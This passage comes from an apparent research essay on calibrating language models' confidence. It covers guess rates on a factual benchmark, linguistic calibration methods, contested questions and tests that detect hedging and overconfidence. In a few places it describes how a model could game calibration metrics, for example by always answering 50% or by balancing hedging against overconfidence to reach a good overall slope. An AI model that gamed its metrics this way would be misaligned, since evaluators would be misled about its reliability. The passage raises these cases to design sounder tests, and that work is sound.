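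The threshold rule works poorly for event forecasts. If the threshold is 75%, a model that gives an election result a 70% chance would have to say "I don't know", even though 70% might be just what a user needs to decide whether to buy insurance. A proper scoring rule can grade the 70% directly, so the model has no reason to decline to answer.

### How often do leading models guess?

One current test that does penalize wrong answers is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which asks factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining. This scoring matches Kalai and colleagues' rule at a threshold of 50%. Artificial Analysis also reports what it calls a hallucination rate, or guess rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all replies that were not fully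 right, including partly right answers and refusals.

Guess rates varied widely among leading models in autumn 2026. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The table breaks down the replies of four models. Artificial Analysis publishes most of the figures, and the rest are calculated from those, with small rounding errors.

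| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Guess rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.1 and Argon have the same net score, although one guesses whenever it can and the other hardly ever does. Which is better depends on the cost of an error. With a penalty of 9 points for each wrong answer, Argon would come first with a score of about 30, and both Claude models would be far below zero. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 would come first. (Models that knew about the larger penalty might answer fewer questions.)

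A low guess rate alone proves little, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%. On an older version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model. Argon answers nearly half the questions correctly, so it clearly doesn't decline almost everything, but it may still decline too often. Carbon's share of right answers was about 10 percentage points higher than Argon's, while its share of wrong answers was only 2 or 3 points higher. If both models know the same facts, Argon declined questions that it could have answered correctly about 80% of the time, but Carbon may know more.

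A high guess rate can be misleading too. Suppose a model is certain of its answers to half the questions and has a 60% chance on each of the others. It should answer everything to maximize its net score. It then gets 80% right and 20% wrong, for a net score of 60, but its guess rate is 100% because it never declined. If it declined the uncertain half, its guess rate would be 0% and its net score only 50.

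The guess rate also depends on the questions. Argon's rate was 15% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which used the older version of the test. After Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones, the same model's rate fell to 4%.

To find out whether a model declines too often, testers could require it to answer the questions it had declined. Declining was sensible if it got only 5% of them right, but if it got 60% right, it had been withholding useful answers. Asking for a stated confidence with every answer would give more information, because each user could then apply their own threshold.

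Test makers have begun to count guessing in overall rankings. The latest version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on this test and 5% to a low guess rate. If the index adds the two in those proportions, a model that gets half the questions right and has a guess rate of 50% raises its score with another guess only if that guess has more than about a two-thirds chance of being right.

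### Hedging in ordinary prose

Assistants hedge mostly with words such as "likely", "possibly" and "it depends", and readers disagree about what probabilities those words convey. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later wrote that he had meant a probability of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

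One solution is to score the reader's forecast instead of the model's. Band, Li, Ma and Hashimoto (2024) did this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They first fine-tuned a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters to include statements of confidence in its paragraphs, such as "I estimate a 30% chance". Then, during reinforcement learning, the model wrote a paragraph, a simulated reader used it to give probabilities for the answers to a related question, and the model's reward depended on a proper score of those probabilities. Forecasts based on the trained model's paragraphs were better calibrated than forecasts based on paragraphs from models trained only to be factual, and about as accurate. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions.

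This kind of reward favors decisive wording only when the evidence supports it. Suppose a claim has an 85% chance of being true, and readers take each phrase in the table to mean the probability beside it.

| Wording | Readers' probability | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|
| "It could go either way" | 50% | −0.69 |
| "Probably" | 70% | −0.48 |
| "Very likely" | 88% | −0.43 |
| "Almost certainly" | 99% | −0.70 |

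The reward also discourages ambiguity. If the chance of an attack on Yugoslavia really was 65%, and half of Kent's readers took "a serious possibility" to mean 20% and the other half 80%, their average log score would be −0.92. Writing "65%" would raise it to −0.65, and even writing "50%" would raise it to −0.69.

The method depends on how well the simulated reader resembles real ones. If real readers take "probably" to mean 60% and the simulated reader takes it to mean 75%, the model will learn wording that sounds too doubtful to people.

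*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewords a model's answer without training the model. The method samples 20 replies to the same question and groups them by meaning. If 14 replies agree, the starting confidence is 70%. Platt scaling, fitted to other questions with known answers, corrects that number. The method then looks up phrases that convey the corrected confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer using them.

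Yeh and colleagues built the list of phrases by collecting expressions of doubt and certainty from three commercial models and having another model insert them into statements that nobody could check. Three small language models, standing in for human readers, judged how confident each statement sounded. The list includes the average and spread of their judgments for each phrase, so it shows which phrases readers interpret differently.

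Across five open models, the calibration error of the wording fell by an average of 45% to 59% on three sets of factual questions. When the correction came from a different set of questions, the error fell by 30% to 62%. The method did better than telling a model to hedge, which adds doubt without indicating how much is appropriate for each answer. It also did better than giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list of phrases.

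The method takes a lot of compute because it generates 20 replies, and its simulated readers may differ from people, although Yeh and colleagues compared them with human judgments. Agreement among the replies is also a less obvious guide to confidence in forecasts, because a model might answer "yes" all 20 times when an event has a 70% chance of happening.

Yeh and colleagues also propose a measure called Faithfulness Divergence, which estimates how much readers would have to change their beliefs after learning whether the answer was right. They use it only to evaluate texts, but as a training reward it would encourage hedging. When readers largely agree about the wording, the penalty is close to (1 − m)/(2m) for a right answer and m/(2(1 − m)) for a wrong one, where m is the average probability that readers take from the text. The expected penalty is lowest when the log-odds of m are half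 those of the true probability, so a claim with an 85% chance of being true would score best if it sounded about 70% likely. The penalty also approaches zero as readers disagree more, which would reward the vagueness that Kent complained about.

### Questions without an outcome

Some questions, such as whether capital punishment is wrong or whether a country should admit more immigrants, will never have an observable outcome. A proper scoring rule needs an outcome, so a developer who trains a model to give probabilities for such claims has to grade them by raters' approval, which teaches the model what the raters believe.

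A model can be right to decline to give a number on a contested moral question. This isn't hedging toward fifty percent, because the model isn't suppressing evidence about an outcome. A seemingly neutral answer of 50% would be worse, because it implies that the two sides are equally likely to be right, which many people on both sides would dispute. Some philosophers do assign probabilities to moral claims to guide decisions under moral uncertainty, and a model can help a user reason that way, but no record of past results could show whether its moral probabilities are calibrated.

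A contested question often contains factual questions that have outcomes. For example, whether a state should raise its minimum wage depends partly on values, but also on factual questions such as whether teenage employment will fall by more than 2% within two years of the increase. A useful assistant would give a forecast for employment, explain which values count for and against the increase, and let the user weigh them. Developers can score the forecast in the usual way. They can also check that the model still answers plainly when a factual question merely sounds political, such as who won an election.

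Some questions about the distant past or future are factual, or close to it, but have answers no one can check, such as whether a war would have happened under another president. A model can reasonably give a probability for such a question if its forecasts on similar questions with known outcomes have been reliable. The less the question resembles those, the less that record supports the probability.

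### A test for hedging and overconfidence together

Developers need to test for both overconfidence and hedging, because a model can pass a test for either one by erring in the other direction. Four measurements together detect both: the calibration slope, resolution, improvement over the base rate, and agreement between a question and its negation. The table applies them to six hypothetical forecasters, using the earlier example in which half the events have an 85% chance and half have a 15% chance. Skill is the percentage by which a forecaster's average Brier score improves on the 0.25 that results from always predicting the base rate.

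| Forecasts | Slope | Resolution | Skill | Question plus negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% and 15% | 1 | 0.12 | 49% | 1.00 |
| Always 50% | undefined | 0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 60% and 40% | 4.3 | 0.12 | 24% | 1.00 |
| 97% and 3% | 0.5 | 0.12 | 43% | 1.00 |
| 50% on a random half, 85% or 15% on the rest | 1 | 0.06 | 24% | 1.00 |
| 94% and 32% (leans toward "yes") | 1 | 0.12 | 41% | 1.26 |

The forecaster who answers 50% on half the questions can be detected by its low resolution, but not by its slope. The forecaster who leans toward "yes" has a perfect slope and full resolution, but can be detected because it assigns too much probability to both a statement and its opposite.

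Checking for contradictions doesn't require known outcomes, so a developer can use it on questions about next year. In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) propose making consistency a training goal, so that a model gives opposite answers to contradictory statements. They warn that this goal needs to be combined with ordinary training on correct answers, because a model can achieve consistency trivially. For example, a model that always says 50% is consistent, because its probabilities for a statement and its negation add up to 100%. Artificial Analysis already tests whether models' decisions stay the same when a question is negated or its options are reworded.

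Developers should report all four measurements separately for easy and hard questions, because opposite errors can cancel out when the two are combined. Take the model described earlier that gives 70% to whichever outcome it favors. If it is right on 95% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones, with equal numbers of each, it is right 72.5% of the time and looks almost perfectly calibrated. Its slope is about 1.1 overall, but 3.5 on the easy questions and 0 on the hard ones.

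The sorting has to use something other than the model's own mistakes, such as how well a group of other forecasters did on similar questions. Otherwise the model's unlucky forecasts would end up in the "hard" group and make the model look overconfident. Splitting the questions also requires many more of them. Three levels of difficulty would need at least 1,200 questions, by the minimum that Van Calster and colleagues cite for a calibration curve.

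Low resolution could also mean that the evidence was poor, so testers should compare the model's resolution with that of other models and skilled people given the same articles.

These measurements work better as a check after training than as a reward during it. A model rewarded for an overall slope of 1 could hedge on easy questions and overstate its confidence on hard ones until the errors balanced. Developers can avoid that incentive by training with a proper scoring rule, adding a reward for accuracy when the model also chooses the answer, and keeping the test questions out of training.
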